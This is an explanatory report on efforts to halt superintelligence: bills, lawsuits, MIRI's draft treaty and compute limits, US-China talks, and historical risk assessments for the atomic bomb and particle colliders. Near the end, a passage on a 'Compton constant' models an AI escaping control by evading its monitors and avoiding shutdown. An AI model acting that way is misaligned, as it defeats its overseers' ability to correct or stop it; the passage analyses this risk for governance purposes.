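ControlAI has done the most to turn the idea into legislation. It says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, and that over 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada support its campaign. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. That month an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Three days later, more than 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

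Researchers could use the extra time from a slowdown to find faults, so Miotti goes too far when he says that slowing down alone would do nothing about the danger of extinction. But he is right that a slowdown by itself does not limit what companies eventually build.

The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A board of experts would advise the department, but no degree of expert agreement would lift the ban on superintelligence. On this point the bill is much stricter than the 2025 statement, although a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote.

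Employees of the AI companies are among its supporters. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Since the November elections, Sanders has urged what he calls the new Democratic majority to pass the ban, but Trump has resisted far milder oversight and could veto it.

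Sanders had tried another route in March. His bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. It would be easy to check whether anyone was building a data centre and whether Congress had passed a law, but neither would show that AI had become safe.

### The lawsuits

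On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued the leading American AI companies in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), the plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

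The nonprofits rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and failing to protect other people's computers from unauthorised access. When the article appeared, the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

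The plaintiffs have to prove their case, which reverses the burden of proof in the 2025 statement. They try to do so with the defendants' own words, quoting Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and a warning in Anthropic's share registration that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Such quotations make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. They are weaker evidence for this order, because Amodei was talking about the whole future of AI and the plaintiffs want to stop the next model. The July attack on Hugging Face may help the plaintiffs more in court, since it has already happened and had an identifiable victim.

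Under the order, each company would have its own ceiling, so whichever defendant was ahead on the day of the ruling would stay ahead of the others. Companies that nobody sued, including all the Chinese ones, could carry on and overtake the defendants. The judge would also need a way to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another, and the companies themselves have not agreed on one.

State governments are asking courts to put conditions on OpenAI's development of new models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request is still pending. In October eight other states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. They want courts to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can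 ensure they are aligned with human values. If these states win, a few judges may have to decide what counts as aligned without a scientific consensus to guide them.

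## Draft treaties that would halt development

The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition but didn't explain how one would work. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, tried to work out the details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement with a commentary on each article. In July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a shorter paper of the same name in the proceedings of a conference run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The paper describes the same design and presents it as what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

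The agreement would be a halt because it has no end date, and it might last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. MIRI's earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied more on a central international authority, while the newer one leaves most of the checking to those two countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the November 2025 text, so the limits reflect the AI of 2025, and the drafters call their numbers best guesses.

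### What would become illegal

Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The agreement therefore limits the compute used in each training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Legal without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal if American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing and the developer uses only approved methods |
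| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

The 10²⁴ limit is low. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Today's largest models use about a thousand times the limit, if the critic quoted by Hot Air is right. The first models trained under the agreement would be much weaker than the ones people already have.

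People could keep using existing models. Governments can't recall a model that anyone can download, but the limit on further training would stop developers from greatly improving it. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would also stay legal.

A limit on compute avoids most of the trouble legislators have had defining superintelligence. The draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no court could safely test. But it also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would only have to prove how much compute the developer used.

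The draft agreement would let people keep running existing models, which was a safer choice in 2025 than it is now. The drafters assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. They warn that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments will have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. Using such a model to look for better algorithms would break the agreement, but to detect this, inspectors would have to find out what users were asking the model to do, and the drafters don't know how hard that would be.

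### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

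Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some computations to see whether the owner had described them honestly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

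New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce them. Existing chips are harder to track. The table below uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed to show how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit and to match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

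| Hidden H100 chips | Could inspectors find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No registration required | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |

A country could hide enough chips to break the agreement within two weeks, but probably not enough to train a model as large as today's biggest. Monitoring chips would therefore work quite well with the algorithms of 2025, but less well as algorithms improve.

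### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

A slowdown can still work if better algorithms produce some gains, but even small gains defeat the purpose of a halt if they build up for long enough.

Estimates of those gains vary. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses a 2024 finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the halving time is h months, then after t months it takes

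C × 2^(−t/h)

The next table applies this to a limit that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Halving time | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run at the limit is worth after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until it matches 10²⁷ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ | 11.6 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 |

On the central estimate, developers could legally build the equivalent of today's largest models in under seven years. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold yearly fall, which is slightly faster than the rate in the bottom row. At that rate, developers could do it in just under four years.

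The coalition could lower the limit every year to compensate. That would work for a while, but if the limit had to halve every 8 months, it would fall to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years, which a single H100 could perform in less than nine hours. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

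All these figures assume that research continues at its past pace. A halt would probably slow it, though AI that does research could speed it up. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, which is equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limit obsolete before anyone could change it.

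### Restricting research

For these reasons MIRI's agreement restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research.

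To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They mention paying researchers to do other work, as a programme set up in 1994 did with former Soviet nuclear scientists.

American law already restricts some ideas. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have done so in 1979, but the government dropped its case to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, since companies and universities worldwide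 use methods close to the ones it would restrict.

The drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They concede that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and computers. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a serious danger, but it doesn't make the surveillance safe. Carlsmith thinks that enough monitoring to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be "extremely scary", and much worse than monitoring chips.

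### Countries that refuse or cheat

If only the United States halted development, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Members would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the coalition could end that access too. These restrictions would give countries a strong reason to join, but a country with doubts about the risk might reasonably call them coercion.

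If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means at their disposal" to stop the work. Carlsmith says more explicitly that enforcing any such agreement may require the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, and suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centres where their rivals could hit them. That could discourage cheating, but a strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers.

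Secret cheating is harder to deal with. Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100s and its researchers keep improving algorithms at the central rate. After about four and a half years, the job that would have taken 32 years needs a hundredth of the compute and takes four months. A small secret team with few chips would probably make slower progress, but the other members couldn't be sure of that, and each might start a secret programme in case its rivals already had one.

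MIRI's draft treaty allows the United States and China to check each other with their own intelligence services, so neither has to trust an international agency. Those services have long experience counting missiles and finding large buildings, but a small research group, such as twenty mathematicians in an unmarked office, would be much harder to find.

### Would governments have a reason to keep the agreement?

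Carlsmith thinks people give up on restraint too easily. He gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both wait. Your country should then race if its rival races, but if the rival waits, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and victory is probably not worth that. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and an agreement lasts only as long as somebody enforces it.

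This resembles Katja Grace's game with a middling chance of destruction. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, because hunters who trust one another can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better chasing a hare. A country that assumes its rival will cheat can therefore start the race it feared.

The argument works only if both governments believe the risk is real. A leader who puts the risk at 0.1% will race even if the rival waits. Expert agreement might convince a sceptical leader that winning the race is dangerous. But it would have to convince leaders in both countries, and each would have to know that the other was convinced.

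Opponents who accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down should also say what they would do in those scenarios. Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die." He points out that governments can make enormous efforts once they take a threat seriously, as the Allies did when they mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

He warns just as clearly that a global halt could give dangerous power to the institution that enforced it. Democracies could also lose their lead over authoritarian states, a risk he thinks people who worry about AI safety often dismiss too quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement.

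Overall, Carlsmith supports serious work towards international restraint. He expects that a large coalition could control compute well enough to prevent a disaster for at least a few years, but doubts that a halt could last for decades, mainly because of algorithms.

Whether a few years would be enough depends on who does the alignment research. Carlsmith hopes AI systems can do much of it, which would let researchers achieve a lot in a short pause. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because the AI systems would have to be trustworthy before anyone knew how to make them so. Carlsmith's view suits a company that wants to keep building AI, but he also argues that the next dangerous step should be illegal until a neutral third party certifies that it is safe, which is far more than the law currently requires of his employer.

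### Who could end the halt?

MIRI's draft agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. MIRI suggests several possible conditions for lifting it, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, "an established consensus" that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. It doesn't say what share of researchers would count as a consensus.

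The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that must agree unanimously on major decisions. Either could veto a permanent change to the compute limits, even if every alignment researcher thought it was safe to continue. Each could also use its veto to bargain over something else, such as tariffs or Taiwan.

Carlsmith warns against setting a very high standard for ending a halt, because waiting carries risks too. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year, and the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger from AI by more than those amounts each year.

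Suppose the danger from AI starts at 20% and research halves it every five years. Someone who cared only about the survival of people alive today would end the halt after about nine years, with the danger still near 6%. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would wait about 24 years, until it was around 0.7%. If the research stopped making progress, both would end the halt, however high the danger still was. MIRI would probably keep waiting, and could fairly reply that nobody can measure the danger precisely enough to use such a rule.

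To show that a new, powerful model is safe enough to approve, an American company might also have to reveal its best methods to inspectors who include Chinese officials. Carlsmith expects those methods to leak, which would help any secret project and shorten the time a halt could safely last. MIRI's draft already requires developers to show inspectors all their code and data for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Disclosure is less of a problem during the halt, when developers may use only approved methods, but it becomes a bigger one once the coalition wants to allow anything new.

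Countries that built advanced AI together could avoid guarding secrets from each other. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for such a project. Carlsmith worries that a single project would concentrate power even more than a halt would.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No government has adopted anything like MIRI's agreement. The drafters admit that the political will doesn't exist. They propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence and make each country's AI work easier to see.

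The United States and China took roughly that kind of step in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

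Despite its American name, the US-China dialogue is not evidence that either country wants to restrict superintelligence. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which also quotes a Chinese government statement that calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording.

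The incident channel still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

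In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a later agreement, since inspectors would need tests that both countries accept. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

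## How the risk of ending the world was judged for the atomic bomb and particle colliders

Any plan to stop AI until it is safe enough needs somebody to judge a risk to the whole world. Physicists have judged such a risk at least twice, for the atomic bomb in the 1940s and for two particle colliders from 1999. Both times they concluded the danger was negligible and went ahead.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

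In 1942 about eight physicists were working on the theory of the bomb at Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to set off more reactions, they could spread around the planet.

Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely", and his result soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski then did a much better calculation at Los Alamos.

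Bethe (1946) explained the reasoning to the public. The air or water around a bomb reaches roughly a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star reaches about 20 million. Even in a star, the most important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. The Sun stays hot because its heat can hardly escape, but a bomb heats a small volume that quickly radiates its energy away.

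Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would add to the air with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, since a fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they lacked data, they assumed whatever made a fire more likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

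They wrote that some more complicated kind of burning remained a "distant possibility", and they wanted more research because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Later work supported them. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans could burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in them.

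### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton said he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Nautilus uses the first figure, and *The Guardian* used the second in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

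The origin of both numbers is unclear. The 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. He once wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival.

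If three in a million really was the limit, its cost in expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die) is easy to work out. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945:

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.3 × 10⁹ = 6,900

Horgan's version of the figure gives about 770 expected deaths. The war killed more than 20,000 people on an average day, so a general might have accepted either number to end it a day sooner.

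But the sum counts only people who were already alive. Kent crudely estimates that 10¹⁷ people could still be born if humanity lasts as long as the Earth, and three in a million of those is 300 billion. Compton may not have been thinking in expected deaths. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which suggests he would not have taken the chance at any odds.

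### The collider reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before it started, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he also mentioned strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter that might convert every nucleus they touched into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. He called that disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported it anyway. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

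In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues identified four conditions that a strangelet disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make one. They gave separate reasons for doubting each condition and considered these theoretical arguments sufficient.

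It also offered evidence from cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly arrive from space. The argument is simplest for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was completing near Geneva. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth since it formed in collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's. They expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, has survived about a billion.

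This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and may fly through the planet. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so what they create can be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

For black holes, Ellis and colleagues filled the gap in the argument by looking at other objects. Electrically charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and neutral ones inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. All of these bodies still exist. Theory also predicts that such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.

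The risk from strangelets was harder to rule out. The RHIC panel pointed out that the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. The Moon's survival would provide no useful limit on the risk if strangelets formed only when gold hits gold, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest, but the panel found these assumptions far-fetched.

### Kent's case for much stricter limits

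The Brookhaven panel and a second group, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, used such evidence to set upper bounds on the risk. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bounds by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence for the bound | Highest risk it allows over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
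| The observed rate of exploding stars, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| The Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

These bounds are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero. His test is whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound. He thinks the government would never have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the second bound is not reassuring enough by itself.

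The first version of the Brookhaven report allowed for a risk of about 1 in 10,000 under its most cautious assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised it, the panel removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original text, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have them reauthorised.

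He based a better limit on Britain's rules for nuclear waste. Under those rules, work to reduce a danger must continue until its risk is below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times that number, so by the same standard the risk of ending the world must be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. This limit is about two million times stricter than the main bound from exploding stars. If future people count equally, it falls to 10⁻²² per year.

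De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent answers that one danger is no excuse for adding another, avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 extra people a year would get little sympathy by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

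He is more sympathetic to the complaint that he leaves out the benefits of physics. He concedes that these benefits might justify a looser limit, but says a laboratory should then argue that the risk is worth taking and stop calling it negligible.

Kent's limit may also be impossible to meet because no argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is so small. A laboratory that calculated a risk of 10⁻¹⁶ would satisfy the limit, but the chance that its argument was wrong would be greater than 10⁻¹⁶.

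### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the risk in the report. In a world of 6.5 billion people, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

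The next table shows two ways of trying to bring the total down.

| Safety case | Calculated risk | Chance that the case is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Same argument with a much lower result | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| A second, independent argument added | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

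Adding a second argument that would fail for unrelated reasons helps far more than making the calculated risk a million times smaller, which achieves almost nothing. The LHC's case on black holes is stronger than any single tiny number because it combines several arguments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that case, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument has an error rate anywhere near that low.

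A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked as closely as the top journals do. Weapons physicists at Los Alamos also made a mistake in 1954, when they predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

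The RHIC safety case also had a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, but RHIC had already been running for five years.

The weak spot in this reasoning is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The result depends on it completely, yet Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. It could be tiny, since a mistake in a paper about strangelets doesn't make strangelets exist. If it is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds only 10⁻¹² to the risk, and the original report was fine. Many physicists would say the chance is at least that small, and they might be right, but they would be judging how strange the universe could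 be, which can't be worked out from collider calculations.

Ord and colleagues wanted an interdisciplinary group to work on these numbers before anyone relied on the LHC's safety report alone, but CERN went ahead without one.

### Who made the decisions

At Los Alamos, the people building the bomb also judged the danger, and wartime secrecy kept everyone else out. Brookhaven's director chose the panel that assessed RHIC. CERN's management commissioned two reviews of the LHC, and four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, so Brookhaven also had a competitor to consider.

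Physicists had to do the calculations, because a panel that excluded everyone with a stake in particle physics would have struggled to follow them. But knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't qualify anyone to decide what risk is acceptable, and no public body had set a limit for the physicists to apply. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before an experiment was ready, and wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggested adding a "red team" to attack the safety case.

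Physicists broadly agreed that the colliders were safe, so nobody had to decide what to do if experts disagreed, as they already do about AI.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

AI has no counterpart to the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays were reassuring because many are more energetic than anything a collider can produce. The AI models used safely so far are all weaker than the superintelligence people worry about. There is also no theory of neural networks from which to calculate the risk, as there was for burning nitrogen.

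Tegmark, who had found the flaw in the RHIC argument, proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", which he and three MIT students define as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He said it wasn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". PC Gamer reports that he wants several companies to calculate the constant by an agreed method, to create political pressure for safety, and that his own calculations put it at 90%.

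Risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. One objection is that nobody has the data to calculate the probability of ending the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a general form of this objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either.

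That is a good reason to ask for estimates, but it doesn't justify calling them constants. An estimate of 90% from Tegmark and one of 1% from a company might reflect different assumptions about how AI will behave, with no shared measurement to settle which is right. Compton's number is a poor model for these estimates because it probably didn't come from a calculation.

Companies could make the exercise more useful by copying the RHIC panel and listing the separate things that would have to go wrong. Suppose a model escapes control only if it is capable of escaping, it tries to, its monitors miss the attempt, and nobody can shut it down afterwards. If each of these steps has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. But a model that is capable of escaping may also be good at fooling its monitors and avoiding shutdown. If the first step has a 10% chance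 and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 7%. Two companies that published such lists could at least see where they disagreed.

The argument-error formula would also apply to any company that reported a very low risk. If a company put the risk at one in a million, but there was a 5% chance that its safety case was flawed and a 10% chance of losing control if it was, the total risk would be about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the reported figure. The correction matters much less for someone who already puts the risk at 10% or more, and doubts about the argument could just as easily lower that estimate.

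A company's risk estimate would also need to be compared with a limit. Kent's advice to agree on the limit before calculating the risk is especially important here, because a company that has already spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk it calculates.

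## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Adrian Kent conceded that the benefits of an experiment might justify a looser limit on risk, as long as its supporters argued for them openly. AI could bring far greater benefits than a particle collider. If it cured most diseases or made everyone several times richer, people might reasonably accept some danger. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much, and their answers range from almost none to more than 90%.

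### The break-even rule

The simplest calculation compares two futures. Let V₁ be the value of the future if AI goes well, V₀ the value of the future without AI, and p the probability that AI kills everyone, an outcome worth zero. Building AI has the higher expected value if

(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p* = 1 − V₀/V₁

A person who expects to live 40 more years without AI and 60 with it would accept a risk of death from AI of up to 1 − 40/60, or one third. At that limit she gains nothing, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years averages out to the 40 years she already expected. This calculation also leaves out any option besides taking the risk now and going without AI. A 30% risk is below the limit, but taking it would be foolish if another year of work could reduce it to 10%.

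The limit falls if later years are worth less to her than earlier ones. If each of the 20 extra years is worth half as much as one of the first 40, V₁ is 50 and the limit is 20%. If each is worth a quarter as much, the limit is 11%. Most people seem to value extra years less. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, although flipping gives the same average lifespan as not flipping.

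Extra income justifies less risk than one might expect. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. If AI permanently doubled that person's consumption, each year would be worth at most seven times $40,000 instead of six, so the highest risk of death worth accepting in exchange would be at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The actual limit would be lower, because the second $40,000 buys less important things than the first.

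### Jones's cut-off risks

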